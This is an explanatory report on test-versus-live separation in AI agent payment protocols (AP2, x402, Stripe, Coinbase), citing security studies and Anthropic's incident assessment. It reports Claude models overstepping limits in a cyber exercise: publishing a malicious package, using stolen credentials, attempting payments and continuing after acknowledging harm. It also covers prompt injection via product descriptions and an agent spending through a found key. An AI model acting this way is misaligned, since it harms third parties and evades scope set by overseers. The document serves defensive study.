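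| Role | In the lamp order | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The customer's AI agent | Finds the lamp and prepares the mandates |
| Trusted surface | A confirmation screen in the customer's wallet app | Shows the mandates to the customer and obtains consent |
| Credential provider | The company behind the wallet | Checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token |
| Merchant | The lamp shop | Signs the checkout and checks the Checkout Mandate |
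| Merchant payment processor | The shop's payment company | Checks that the token is for this checkout and processes the payment |

The trusted surface must be ordinary software without a language model. AP2 assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, in which instructions in the text an agent reads change its behavior. It therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker and requires ordinary code to check the mandates.

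The Checkout Mandate is for the seller and covers what the agent may buy. The Payment Mandate is for the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor, and covers whom the agent may pay, how much, and from which card or account. Each mandate can be closed, authorizing one exact purchase, or open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find.

A hash connects the two closed mandates. When the agent is ready to buy, the shop signs a checkout record that lists the lamp and its price. The agent's software computes a hash of that record, a short string that changes if anything in the record changes. Both mandates contain the hash, the Checkout Mandate as `checkout_hash` and the Payment Mandate as `transaction_id`. An agent can't use permission to pay for the lamp to buy a sofa, because the sofa's checkout has a different hash.

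### The $40 order with the customer present

If the customer is there to approve the purchase, the order goes like this:

1. The agent asks the shop for a checkout, and the shop returns a signed one for a $40 lamp.
2. The agent chooses a card from the customer's wallet and drafts both closed mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows them to the customer, who approves with a fingerprint, for example. The software then signs them.
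4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with its own checkout.
6. The shop sends the token to its payment processor. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and charges $40.
7. The shop issues a Checkout Receipt and the processor issues a Payment Receipt.

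The signed Payment Mandate might contain the following, with made-up values:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "transaction_id": "NivWhuqf...",
  "payee": {
    "id": "lamp_shop",
    "name": "Lamp Shop",
    "website": "https://lampshop.example"
  },
  "payment_amount": { "amount": 4000, "currency": "USD" },
  "payment_instrument": {
    "id": "card_1", "type": "card", "description": "Card 1234"
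  }
}
```

Each receipt gives the result (success or error), the issuer, the time and a hash of the corresponding mandate. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together are evidence of what the customer approved and what each company saw.

### The same order with the customer absent

Suppose the lamp costs $55 and the customer wants the agent to buy it if the price falls to $40. The customer signs two open mandates and leaves. The open Payment Mandate could include these limits:

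```json
"constraints": [
  { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 4000 },
  { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
    "allowed": [{ "id": "lamp_shop", "name": "Lamp Shop" }] },
  { "type": "payment.reference",
    "conditional_transaction_id": "FzLoxbbt..." }
]
```

The last limit ties the payment to the open Checkout Mandate, which lists the permitted items and can list the permitted sellers. Both open mandates contain the agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use them.

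When the price falls, the shop signs a $40 checkout. The agent writes the closed mandates and signs them with its own key, without asking the customer again. It sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks the amount and the payee. The shop receives the open and closed Checkout Mandates and checks the items. If either can't confirm a limit, it can return the error `unresolved_constraint`, and the agent can ask the customer to approve the exact purchase.

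AP2 defines the amount range in cents, although one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. The separate `payment.budget` limit, for repeated purchases, appears to use dollars. A developer who writes 4000 in both places to mean $40 might allow a total of $4,000.

### Fields that could hold a mark

AP2 has two "modes", but they refer to whether the user is present. A few fields come close to showing whether a payment is a test:

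| Field | What it contains | Why it doesn't settle the mode |
|---|---|---|
| `vct` | The mandate's type and version | Test and live mandates use the same types |
| `aud` | The intended recipient | The examples contain only general names such as "merchant" |
| `payee` | The seller's ID, name and, optionally, website | A test shop can use the real shop's details |
| `payment_instrument` | The card or account | No value is reserved for test cards |
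| `risk_data` | Information for fraud checks | AP2 defines no entry for the mode |

In AP2's sample Payment Mandate, the seller's name is "Demo Merchant", and the card has the ID "stub" and a description ending in 4242, like Stripe's test card. A person would guess that this is a test, but a program that follows the specification would treat these as ordinary values.

AP2's four general error codes also include no equivalent of Stripe's code for an object used in the wrong mode. The documentation suggests an internal environment with "fake payment methods" for people who want to try the protocol without paying, and the sample programs use mock versions of payment companies. In both cases, whether money moves depends on what the agent is connected to.

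A company could mark its test mandates itself, because AP2 allows new types of mandate and new limits. A test mandate might have the type `com.lampshop.test.payment.1`. Programs must match the type exactly, so a live system that expects `mandate.payment.1` should refuse it. A test system that accepts only the test type should refuse live mandates. This would work only among companies that agree on the type's name.

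Adding a "test only" limit to an open mandate would be less reliable. A live system that doesn't recognize the limit must reject the mandate, which is the right result. But the agent may then ask the user to directly approve a closed mandate, which would not contain the limit. If the user approves it without noticing that the limit is missing, the test becomes a real purchase.

### What separation rests on

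The specification doesn't discuss running test and live systems side by side, so the outcomes in the three situations below are inferences from its rules. They depend on which signing keys each system trusts, how the seller identifies itself, whether the credential provider releases real payment tokens, and where the payment goes. The destination is a processor's live account or sandbox for cards, and the network for stablecoins.

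#### Separate test keys

Suppose the lamp shop creates a test wallet whose signing key only its staging site trusts. If an agent sends a mandate from that wallet to the production site, the signature check fails. The staging site will also reject mandates from real wallets if it doesn't trust their keys. This is the closest AP2 comes to Stripe's separate test and live keys, but each system has to maintain its own list of trusted signers.

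Test and production must use different keys to sign for the user, because giving the test agent its own key is not enough. When the user is absent, the shop accepts whichever agent key the open mandate names, provided it trusts the signature on that mandate. If a developer signs the open mandate with a real wallet, the test agent's signature will be valid in production.

The protection also disappears if a system stops checking that certificates come from issuers it trusts. Louck (2026) found in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* that Google's Python sample skips part of the certificate check when its file of trusted issuers is missing. It then accepts a mandate from anyone who signs with a certificate they made themselves. A company that built its production system on that code and forgot the file would also accept test signatures. Google's Go sample does not have this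 flaw.

#### One seller key for staging and production

Suppose instead that the staging site is open to the internet and signs checkouts with the production site's key and shop name. A customer's agent finds it and asks for the lamp. The customer approves, and the credential provider sees a genuine signature, a familiar seller and a price of $40. It receives only a hash of the checkout, so it cannot read the contents for signs of a test. It will probably release a real payment token. What happens next depends on the staging site's processor:

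| Processor behind the staging site | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A mock that approves everything | A success receipt, but no charge and no lamp |
| A sandbox that refuses real cards, such as Stripe's | An error |
| A live account | A real $40 charge for an order that the shop may never ship |

The first result is hard for the agent to detect. A mock processor can issue a receipt with a status of "Success" and an invented payment ID. The agent could check who signed the receipt, but only if it knows which processor the real shop uses.

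The production site should still refuse a mandate for a staging checkout. AP2 requires the shop to compare the hash with that of its latest checkout. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which can handle the rest of an AP2 purchase, adds another check. According to its *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the seller first confirms its own signature on the checkout, then compares the ID, items and totals with the current session. If staging and production share a key, the staging checkout passes the signature check but fails the comparison because production has no such session.

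This depends on the two checkouts having different hashes. The AP2 specification requires a signing method that gives a different result each time, even for the same text. The security section allows other methods if the checkout contains enough random data, and UCP notes that the two rules conflict. If a shop used a method that always gives the same result and copied its production database to staging, including session IDs, two checkouts could be identical, and a mandate for one would also match the other.

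A seller can avoid most of this by giving the staging site its own key, seller ID and web address. UCP makes separate keys practical because each seller publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its website. An open mandate that lists only the production shop as payee would then fail at the staging site.

#### A rehearsal permission that is still valid later

The riskiest case is an open mandate that a developer signs with a real wallet for a rehearsal. It allows one lamp for up to $40 from the lamp shop and omits the expiry time, which is optional in AP2. The rehearsal uses a mock credential provider, so no money moves. Two weeks later, the same agent finds the mandate in its storage while working on a real task and uses it. The signature, agent key, seller and price all pass the checks, and the developer pays $40 for a lamp.

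AP2 leaves the choice among stored mandates to the agent. Its rule against using a mandate twice depends on the receipt. After a success receipt, the agent should reduce what the mandate allows, which for a single purchase normally means it can't use the mandate again. After an error receipt, it may present the mandate again, so a developer who tests a declined payment could leave behind a mandate that still works. A credential provider may reject overlapping uses, but the specification doesn't require it to, and the live provider has no record of the test at the mock provider.

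The agent can also make the opposite error, marking the mandate as used after a successful rehearsal and then refusing to make the customer's real purchase. With mandates for repeated purchases, the verifier has to count earlier uses. If test and live systems share a count, a rehearsal uses up part of the real budget.

A short expiry time is the simplest protection. AP2 recommends the shortest period that still lets the agent finish its task, and its sample open mandates last one hour. A mandate may need to last weeks if a customer is waiting for a price to fall, but a rehearsal rarely needs that long. A developer can also create a new agent key for each rehearsal and delete the private key afterwards, so that no agent can turn a leftover open mandate into a payment.

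### Permissions that work outside their original setting

Security researchers have studied closely related failures, mostly in the context of attacks. Their evidence comes from sample code and purpose-built systems. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) built their own test system for *Beyond the Mandate* because no complete public AP2 deployment existed. The studies can show how an AP2 system might fail, but not how often real users lose money.

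The earliest of these studies, *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (February 2026), by Lan and colleagues, concerns the first version of AP2. It examines two failures, in which somebody uses a mandate a second time or uses it in a different context from the one the user approved. Lan and colleagues propose tying each mandate to its context and accepting it only once. When they removed each protection in turn, they found that neither could replace the other.

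Allowing a mandate to work only once doesn't stop a rehearsal mandate from being used in production if it hasn't already been used successfully. Tying the mandate to the staging site would stop that, but it wouldn't prevent the mandate from being used twice on that site.

Version 0.2 added defenses against mandate reuse, including a hash that ties each closed mandate to its open one. Aviv and colleagues analyzed this version and listed 48 threats across five ways of arranging the agents and their tools. They scored the severity of each threat from 0 to 10, and eight threats reached the "high" band, which starts at 7. Mandate reuse scored 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 with several agents, which could use the same permission at once. Eight outside experts rated a sample of 25 threats and chose the same band in 111 of 120 ratings, so the scores are fairly reproducible, though they are still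 judgments.

One of the eight high-rated threats removes the new defenses. On the test system, an attacker could advertise an address one character different from the correct one and steer an agent to a seller that supported only the first version of AP2. The purchase went ahead without the newer protection against reuse, and the signatures still passed. The suggested fix is for the agent to compare the address exactly and stop if it doesn't match.

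Another high-rated threat involves a credential provider that serves many sellers. In the demonstration, the provider kept its approvals in one store without recording which seller each belonged to, so one seller could obtain a payment token meant for another's customer. A provider that mixed test and live approvals in one store might make a similar mistake without any attacker. Aviv and colleagues suggest labeling each entry with its seller and checking the label at every request, and a test or live label could work the same way.

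### Missing freshness checks

A verifier can detect an old mandate by requiring a nonce, a random value meant for one use. AP2's sample closed mandates contain nonces, but Louck reports that the specification doesn't enforce their freshness and that neither of Google's sample versions corrects this. AP2's own checklists for sellers and credential providers don't mention the nonce, although they refer to a separate draft standard for the signature checks. A production system that issued its own nonce and required it back would refuse a closed mandate from a test. But it wouldn't stop an agent from using an old open mandate to sign a new closed one with the right nonce.

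Receipts have a related weakness. Aviv and colleagues found that AP2 doesn't tie a receipt to the period in which the mandate was valid, so a late receipt could appear to settle an expired mandate.

Timing also matters when two requests arrive together. In Google's samples, the software checks whether a payment token is unused, makes the payment, and only then marks the token as used. Louck reproduced this arrangement and ran 200 trials of each setup:

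| Setup | Trials in which the token paid twice |
|---|---|
| One process | 0% |
| Two processes, 0.1 milliseconds between check and mark | 30% |
| Two processes, 2 milliseconds between check and mark | 57% |
| Two processes starting at exactly the same moment | 100% |

A small test on one process would miss the problem, which could then appear when a busy shop runs several processes. Sending both requests through a single gate reduced double payments to zero.

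### Limits on who can receive the money

If an open Payment Mandate contains a list of allowed payees, version 0.2 of the specification requires the seller to be on it and the credential provider to check this. Louck's listing of unenforced payee limits as another gap in the specification is therefore too strong for this version. The remaining gap is that the list is optional. A rehearsal mandate without one isn't tied to the staging shop or any other shop, unless another limit restricts where it can be used.

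A demonstration by Aviv and colleagues shows how a user can end up approving a mandate without a payee list. The user asked for one camera for at most $50. An update had loosened the instructions for the part of the agent that compares mandates with the user's request. The user then approved open mandates with an $80 maximum and no payee list, after a dishonest seller described the extra $30 as room for checkout costs. The seller charged $80, and every signature was valid. To prevent this, the trusted surface should show the exact maximum, state when no payee limit exists, and refuse anything above what the user asked for.

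Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) report in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that one of Google's two sample shopping agents sets no limits in its mandates. This is less serious than it sounds, because the agent is for purchases where the user is present and approves an exact seller and price. The sample for absent users sets a payee list and an amount range. Developers who start from the first sample and later let it buy on its own would have to add those limits themselves.

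The same study tested whether a seller's product descriptions could mislead the first agent. It ran Google's unmodified sample software with small Gemini models. One attack made the agent look up another customer's payment methods in 90% of trials, and another produced a cart that didn't match the listing in 56%. In a third attack, a false claim about stock led the agent to choose a more expensive product in 73.3% of trials with one model, but only 23.3% with an older one. The attack succeeded in only 1.2% of trials with a model from another company. A product description could also falsely state that a live shop is a demonstration site, and nothing in the mandate would contradict it.

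### Sample code, specification and fixes

Louck counts 14 flaws in version 0.2. Three occur only in the Python sample, eight occur in both the Python and Go samples, and three are gaps in the specification. Louck established all of them by reading the code and confirmed one on a running system. The difference matters to a company that writes its own software, because it can avoid mistakes in the samples but will inherit gaps in the rules. These findings bear most directly on whether a permission stays where the user gave it:

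| Finding | Where the problem lies |
|---|---|
| Certificate check skipped when the trusted list is missing | Python sample |
| Credential provider doesn't check who is asking | Python sample |
| One token can pay twice | Both samples |
| Software accepts revoked tokens | Both samples |
| No check that a nonce is fresh | Specification |
| Customer's email address accepted without proof | Specification |
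| Payee list optional | Specification |
| Fraud information that the agent can change | Sample code, according to Aviv and colleagues |

The last finding is a reason not to put a test marker in `risk_data`. In Google's sample, the agent fills in that field and nobody verifies it, so an agent could remove the marker or add a false one. Aviv and colleagues recommend accepting `risk_data` only inside the signed mandate or with a signature from an authorized source.

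Several proposed fixes leave AP2 itself unchanged. Louck offers a gateway between agents and payment services that checks callers and prevents double payments, but it doesn't cover nonce freshness or payee limits. Louck and colleagues propose comparing the final cart with what the seller displayed and asking the user before the agent chooses a more expensive match. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner that looks for known weaknesses. It found between half and all of the relevant threats, depending on the setup, but this result comes only from the team's own test system.

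Google declined Louck's AP2 reports under its reward program for flaws in open-source software, placing them in the program's OT2 and OT3 tiers. That decision reflects the program's priorities and doesn't show that the findings are wrong. Louck also filed three security advisories on GitHub, where Google hosts the code. The AP2 project has an open issue about its conflicting rules for checkout signatures. Work on the specification has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login and identity standards, so a shared test marker would probably have to come from there.

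## Stablecoin payments by agents: test networks and main networks

An agent can also pay by sending stablecoins from a wallet, without a card or an account with the seller. One standard for such payments is x402, named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, developed x402 and then gave it to the x402 Foundation. The x402 Foundation, which is hosted by the Linux Foundation, began operating in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Stripe (Linux Foundation, 2026).

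In x402, the blockchain network determines whether a payment is real. Tokens have value on a main network, or mainnet, but not on a test network, or testnet, where developers get them free from services called faucets. Many x402 examples use the Base network, its testnet Base Sepolia, and USDC, a stablecoin worth one dollar. The seller's server specifies the network and the buyer's software signs a payment for that network, so a payment can go through on the wrong network only if both sides' software accepts it.

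### A one-cent payment

Suppose the lamp shop's agent wants a report on competitors' prices from a data service that charges one cent. Under *x402 Specification v2*, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent's client, the program that makes its web requests, asks for the report.
2. The server replies that payment is required and lists the payments it accepts.
3. The client chooses one that it supports and signs an authorization with the wallet's private key.
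4. The client repeats the request with the authorization attached.
5. The server sends the authorization to a facilitator, a service that checks and submits payments. The facilitator checks the signature, the wallet's balance, the amount, the recipient and the time limit, and simulates the transfer.
6. The facilitator settles the payment by submitting it to the token's contract, the program on the blockchain that records who owns the tokens.
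7. The server returns the report, along with the transaction's ID and network.

The server's list in step 2 might look like this, with shortened addresses:

```json
"accepts": [{
  "scheme": "exact",
  "network": "eip155:84532",
  "amount": "10000",
  "asset": "0x036C...",
  "payTo": "0x2096...",
  "maxTimeoutSeconds": 60
}]
```

The amount is one cent because USDC has six decimal places. In the network identifier, `eip155` stands for networks compatible with Ethereum, and the number is the chain ID. Base Sepolia, the test network, is `eip155:84532` and Base, the real one, is `eip155:8453`, so the identifiers differ only by a final 2. The first version of x402 used names such as `base-sepolia`, which are easier for a person to check.

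All of this may happen without appearing in the model's input. Coinbase's *Quickstart for Buyers* describes client software that automatically detects the 402 response, pays and repeats the request. Agent software from Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, lets a developer add a step that asks a person to confirm each payment, or turn that step off.

### Why a test signature fails on the mainnet

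The authorization contains the payer, the recipient, the amount, a start time, an expiry time and a nonce, but not the network. The network is in a second set of values that the signature also covers, called the domain. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP 712* defines this way of signing, and sample code from Avalanche, another blockchain network, shows the domain of an x402 payment. With the values in x402's *Networks & Token Support*, the domains for USDC on the two Base networks compare like this:

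| Domain field | Base Sepolia | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Token name | USDC | USD Coin |
| Version | 2 | 2 |
| Chain ID | 84532 | 8453 |
| Token contract | 0x036C... | 0x8335... |

If somebody submits the agent's Base Sepolia signature to the USDC contract on Base, the transfer fails. The contract checks the signature against its own domain, which differs from the one the client signed, so the signature doesn't match the payer's address. The facilitator should catch the problem earlier, because *Exact Scheme*, the x402 rules for fixed-price payments, requires it to check the token contract and the chain. But the contract rejects the transfer even if the facilitator is careless or dishonest.

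The chain ID matters most when a token has the same name and contract address on the test network and the mainnet, as the default stablecoin on a network called HPP does. Without the chain ID, a test signature for that stablecoin might also work on the mainnet. One Ethereum Improvement Proposal leaves the chain ID out of the domain so that one signature can work on several networks, and lists the permitted networks inside the message instead.

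A wrong chain ID can be hard to diagnose. Circle, which issues USDC, warns that this mistake makes the signature "fail silently" in its payment service. By contrast, Stripe's error message for a key used in the wrong mode names both modes, which makes the mistake much easier for an agent to identify.

At Stripe, swapping the key switches a request between test and live mode, but an x402 authorization can't be moved to another network after the client signs it. It also expires quickly (the specification's example is valid for 65 seconds), so an agent couldn't use it weeks after a test, as it could an open mandate that never expires. The buyer's client can also read the network before paying, whereas a shopper with a card often can't tell whether a checkout is live. But the client's signature doesn't prove that its owner wanted a real payment, only that the client accepted the network.

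### One private key, two networks

On Ethereum-compatible networks, a wallet's address depends only on its private key, so the same key controls the same address on Base and Base Sepolia. If a developer creates a wallet for testing and a colleague later sends real USDC to its address, the test agent has real money to spend.

Wallet keys have no equivalent of Stripe's `sk_test_` prefix, so a start-up check can't identify a test wallet from its key. It could instead look up the wallet's address on the mainnet and stop if it finds any tokens there. Avery's *Wallets and Networks*, a guide from a small software vendor, advises developers never to use a wallet on a testnet if it has ever held real funds.

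Suppose the lamp shop's developer ignores this advice and has a wallet with 50 test USDC on Base Sepolia and 25 real USDC on Base. Two test clients use its key, and each has a different rule about networks:

```typescript
// Pays only on Base Sepolia
restricted.register("eip155:84532", new ExactEvmScheme(signer));

// Pays on any Ethereum-compatible network
unrestricted.register("eip155:*", new ExactEvmScheme(signer));
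```

The Python sample in Coinbase's *Quickstart* uses the first rule, and the client sample in x402's *Exact* uses the second. On Monday, the data service is in testing and requires payment on Base Sepolia, so both clients pay with test tokens. That night, the service opens to the public and switches to Base. On Tuesday, each client tries to buy 1,000 reports.

| Network the server accepts | Restricted client | Unrestricted client |
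|---|---|---|
| Base Sepolia | Pays with test tokens | Pays with test tokens |
| Base | Cannot pay | Pays $10 in real USDC |
| Both | Pays with test tokens | May pay with either |

The unrestricted client spends $10 although nobody has changed its code, its key or its instructions. The agent sees successful responses on both days. The restricted client correctly fails on its first request, but an agent that can edit the code might try to fix the error by replacing 84532 with 8453.

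Avery's guide also tells developers to let the server's requirements determine the network. That is reasonable for a client that makes real purchases, but a test client should have a fixed network. If the test wallet has no real funds, following the advice does little harm because a request for real USDC fails. But the agent might then report that its wallet is empty, and somebody might send it real USDC.

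An agent can also find a real service by itself. Coinbase runs a catalog of x402 services called the Bazaar, which it says includes both testnet and mainnet services. An agent with the unrestricted client could search for a price report during a test and buy one with real money.

### Settings that choose the network

In Coinbase's TypeScript sample, one setting keeps the client on the testnet:

```typescript
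const client = new CdpX402Client({ environment: "development" });
```

Without that setting, the client uses Base and pays with real USDC. The developer would notice the omission with a test server, because the client and server would have no network in common, but a payment to a live server would go through.

Coinbase's server software also defaults to real money. According to Coinbase's *Production Configuration*, changing the `environment` setting switches every paid page that doesn't list its own networks. An agent that changes it to test one page could start charging for all of them.

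Fireblocks, a digital-asset software company, chose the opposite default for its facilitator. The software will not start if its settings include a mainnet token, unless the seller has explicitly allowed real payments, and it lists the tokens that caused the problem.

| Software | Network if nobody chooses one |
|---|---|
| Coinbase's TypeScript client | Base |
| Coinbase's TypeScript server | Base and Solana mainnets |
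| Fireblocks's facilitator | Testnets only |
| x402.org's facilitator, the default in x402's packages | Testnets only |

Coinbase's defaults save a step for sellers who are ready to take real payments, but forgetting a setting can cost money. Fireblocks's default stops the server from starting if a setting is forgotten, so the seller will notice the mistake immediately.

A facilitator that handles only testnets gives buyers limited protection, because the seller chooses the facilitator. If the unrestricted client signs a payment for Base and the facilitator refuses it, the seller's server could still send the signed payment to another facilitator before the signature expires.

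### Limits before signing

Payments under x402's fixed-price scheme are irreversible once they settle, which usually takes about a second. To refund a payment, the seller has to send a new transfer to the payer's address. Any protection for the buyer therefore has to work before the client signs.

Coinbase's *Configure Your x402 Client* shows a client that can pay only on the Base Sepolia test network, with limits of one cent per payment and five cents in 24 hours. The client would refuse to pay for a sixth one-cent report within 24 hours, or to make any payment on Base, the main network. Without a limit on each payment, a server that raised its price from one cent to $25 could empty the developer's wallet with a single request.

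The client reserves the money before it sends a payment, so several requests at once shouldn't exceed the daily limit. That might happen with a card whose spending totals update late. If the result of a payment is unclear, the client still counts it as spent. These controls exist only in Coinbase's TypeScript software. In Coinbase's example, the limits also name the test version of USDC, so a developer who switches to Base should change the token in the limits as well as the network.

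A client that retries a payment can still pay for the report twice. The blockchain rejects a second use of the same authorization, but the client may sign a new one while the first payment is still pending. Coinbase tells developers to check the pending transaction before retrying, but an agent that believes it is on a testnet may see no reason to wait.

An agent connected through Base's MCP server can pay on both Base and its test network, Base Sepolia. Base's *x402 payments* recommends a tight spending cap on every request. The cap limits the loss from a mistake but doesn't prevent the mistake.

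All of these limits are in the software that makes the payment. An agent that can run code and read the private key can write a client without them, and then only the wallet's balance limits the loss. The Codex session did something similar when it wrote programs that spent money through a key it had found. If Coinbase manages the wallet, the application never receives the private key, but an agent that can read the wallet's credentials may still be able to request signatures.

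### Testing and production at Stripe and Coinbase

Sellers can accept x402 payments through Stripe, which gives them a deposit address for the USDC and records each payment as PaymentIntent. Stripe's *x402* has sellers change four things to move from live mode to a sandbox:

| Setting | Live mode | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe key | Live key | Sandbox key |
| Deposit address | Created with the live key | Created with the sandbox key |
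| Facilitator | Coinbase's | x402.org's |
| Network | Base | Base Sepolia |

The seller's Stripe key still determines whether Stripe uses sandbox or live mode, but it no longer determines whether the buyer's money moves. The facilitator settles the payment before the seller's server asks Stripe to record it. If the server has a sandbox key but requests payment on Base through Coinbase's facilitator, the buyer pays real USDC before Stripe can detect the mismatch.

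Using the wrong deposit address could be worse. An address isn't tied to one network, so a buyer can send real USDC to an address the seller created in a sandbox. Stripe's guide doesn't explain whether the seller could recover the money. A seller should therefore change all four settings together, and check the network and address again before inviting anyone to pay.

Stripe's guide starts with the live version. Its suggested prompt tells a coding agent to read the page and build a service that charges on Base, and the guide's first paid test "moves real funds". The test charges only one cent, but it seems to conflict with Stripe's ban on live-mode tests with real payment details. A developer who uses the prompt should add an instruction to build and test the sandbox version first.

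Stripe also supports the Machine Payments Protocol, which accepts cards as well as stablecoins. Its sample server has a `livemode` setting, and Stripe recommends running a validation tool against both sandbox and live versions of the server. In a sandbox, the tool makes the test payments automatically.

Coinbase has a separate checkout service for businesses. Its sandbox uses the same API credentials as production, so, unlike with Stripe, a program can't tell from the key which mode it is in. Sandbox payments arrive as test USDC at a shared address on Base Sepolia, and Coinbase warns that they don't appear in the seller's wallets. A seller who sees a successful checkout but no money may be using the sandbox.

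### Real reports for test tokens

If the data service opens to the public while its server still requests payment on Base Sepolia, anyone with free test tokens can buy real reports. The server delivers them because the signatures are valid and the facilitator reports success. After 4,000 reports, the service has received 40 worthless test tokens instead of $40.

Meanwhile, customers whose clients pay only on Base can't buy anything. The seller might not connect their complaints with the network, because the server's records show thousands of successful payments. The seller's address is the same on both networks, but a wallet app that displays only Base will show no income.

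The settlement response includes the network, so the server can compare it with the network it expects. This check comes after settlement but before delivery, so the server can still withhold the report. It is safer to check the network when the server starts, before it quotes a price.

### Tracing a mistaken transfer

The agent mistakes at PocketOS and in the Codex session didn't involve stablecoins, so they aren't evidence of how often agents confuse a testnet with a mainnet. An agent might also send real tokens to the wrong person, misplace a decimal point or follow a dishonest instruction while knowing that the money is real. Locking the client to one network wouldn't prevent those mistakes.

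The blockchain's record of a transfer shows the network, amount and recipient, but not what the agent's owner wanted. An investigator would also need the agent's instructions, the client's network settings and the server's payment request to establish that a mix-up between networks caused a loss. Coinbase's client lets developers run their own code just before it creates a payment. That code can save all three and stop the payment if the task is a test but the client is about to pay on a main network.

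## A model that took the real internet for a simulation

Keys, spending limits and network settings restrict an agent regardless of what it believes. When they leave it a choice, the result depends on whether the agent can tell a test from the real thing. The most detailed evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises in which payments played only a small part. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models reached the real internet during such exercises and gained access to other organizations' systems. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, even on websites where it tried to pay.

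### The attempts to pay

The exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to find a piece of secret data on a fictional company's computers. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described the model's environment as a simulation with no internet access. The company was simulated, but the model could reach the real internet. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the setup, and neither knew that the connection was open.

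Mythos 5 decided to publish a harmful software package on a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. It needed an email address to open an account there, a phone number to get the email address, and money to get the phone number. Anthropic's two accounts mention these attempts:

| What the model tried | What it wrote about it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials for online payment processors | Not reported | No funds |
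| A cryptocurrency payment processor | The simulation's processor might have a "simulate payment" button | No funds |
| A cryptocurrency wallet whose key it did not have | The simulation presumably had a source of cryptocurrency for players | No funds |
| A Stripe checkout page | The checkout was simulated, so it entered a well-known test card | No purchase reported |

Some of these ideas would have been sensible in a real test environment. Stripe's sandboxes simulate payments, and faucets give out free tokens on test networks. But the model was applying these ideas to companies that handle real money.

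The model entered a test card at the Stripe checkout because it thought the shop was fake. Anthropic does not report how Stripe responded or whether the seller's checkout was in live mode. Either way, a test card could not have cost a cardholder anything.

The payment credentials could have been more dangerous, since a working live key can move real money. Anthropic does not say whose credentials they were or whether they were for test or live mode.

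After failing to get money, the model found a free email provider, opened the account and published the package. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model gave up on paying because it couldn't find any money, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it stopped because the money might be real.

### The same evidence in and out of context

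Mythos 5 could recognize a real system when it saw the evidence in isolation. Anthropic's researchers showed each response that the model had received from its tools during the run, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether the response was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies classed 79% of the responses as real.

During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In one of them, it noted that the registry's bot protection looked like the real internet, but it went back to assuming a simulation at its next action. Its written reasoning described 72% of the responses as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

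Some of the model's reasons were poor. According to Anthropic's July report, it didn't recognize the genuine organizations that vouched for the sites' security certificates, and it took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that somebody had staged the systems. An agent handling payments sees the current date on every charge and invoice, so the same mistake could lead it to treat a shop's ordinary records as test data.

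The researchers also paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. When it acknowledged possible harm, they asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and wrote that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%.

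A developer therefore can't rely on an agent in the middle of a job to say whether a payment account is live. After issuing ten refunds, the agent may be less likely to recognize the account as live than it was before the first.

### Signs, statements and reminders

Anthropic then tested what would make Mythos 5 stop. The researchers cut off the transcript at a chosen point, changed what the model had just read, and let it continue. In longer replays, another Claude model simulated the tools' responses. An AI grader decided whether Mythos 5 had still taken the harmful action.

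| What the researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Technical signs that the system was real | It wrote more often that the system might be real, but continued about as often as before |
| A line stating that this was a live host on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays |
| A reminder of the task's scope, as the latest message | It stopped in 90% of replays |
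| The same reminder, one turn earlier | It stopped in 55% |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| No reminder | It never stopped |

The first row shows the widest gap between words and actions. When the model was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without signs of a real system and about 88% of replays with them. It went ahead in about 45% of replays in both cases. In one replay, it wrote that the registry looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

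Stripe's `livemode` field and key prefixes are signs of this kind. They are accurate, but the agent has to notice them and draw the right conclusion. A sentence such as "This is a real customer's money" leaves less to interpret, and the replays suggest it would work better, although the researchers did not test it with a payment.

The timing of a reminder also matters. An agent may issue a refund hundreds of turns after reading the rule in a settings file at the start of a session. The agent's software could instead add a reminder just before each payment. At the 90% rate for Mythos 5, one mistaken refund in ten would still go out, so the reminder can't replace a restricted key or a person's approval.

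These percentages are rough. The replays began partway through a transcript in which the model had already made questionable choices, which may have encouraged more of them. The researchers also could not check every decision by the AI graders. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. The rates don't carry over to payments, because the models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and were told to break into something, which a request to refund $40 would not ask them to do.

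### Real, and permitted

Whether a system is real is only part of what an agent needs to know. In another of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that it had reached a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Replays with extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference:

| What the researchers added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 still acted on the company's site |
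|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
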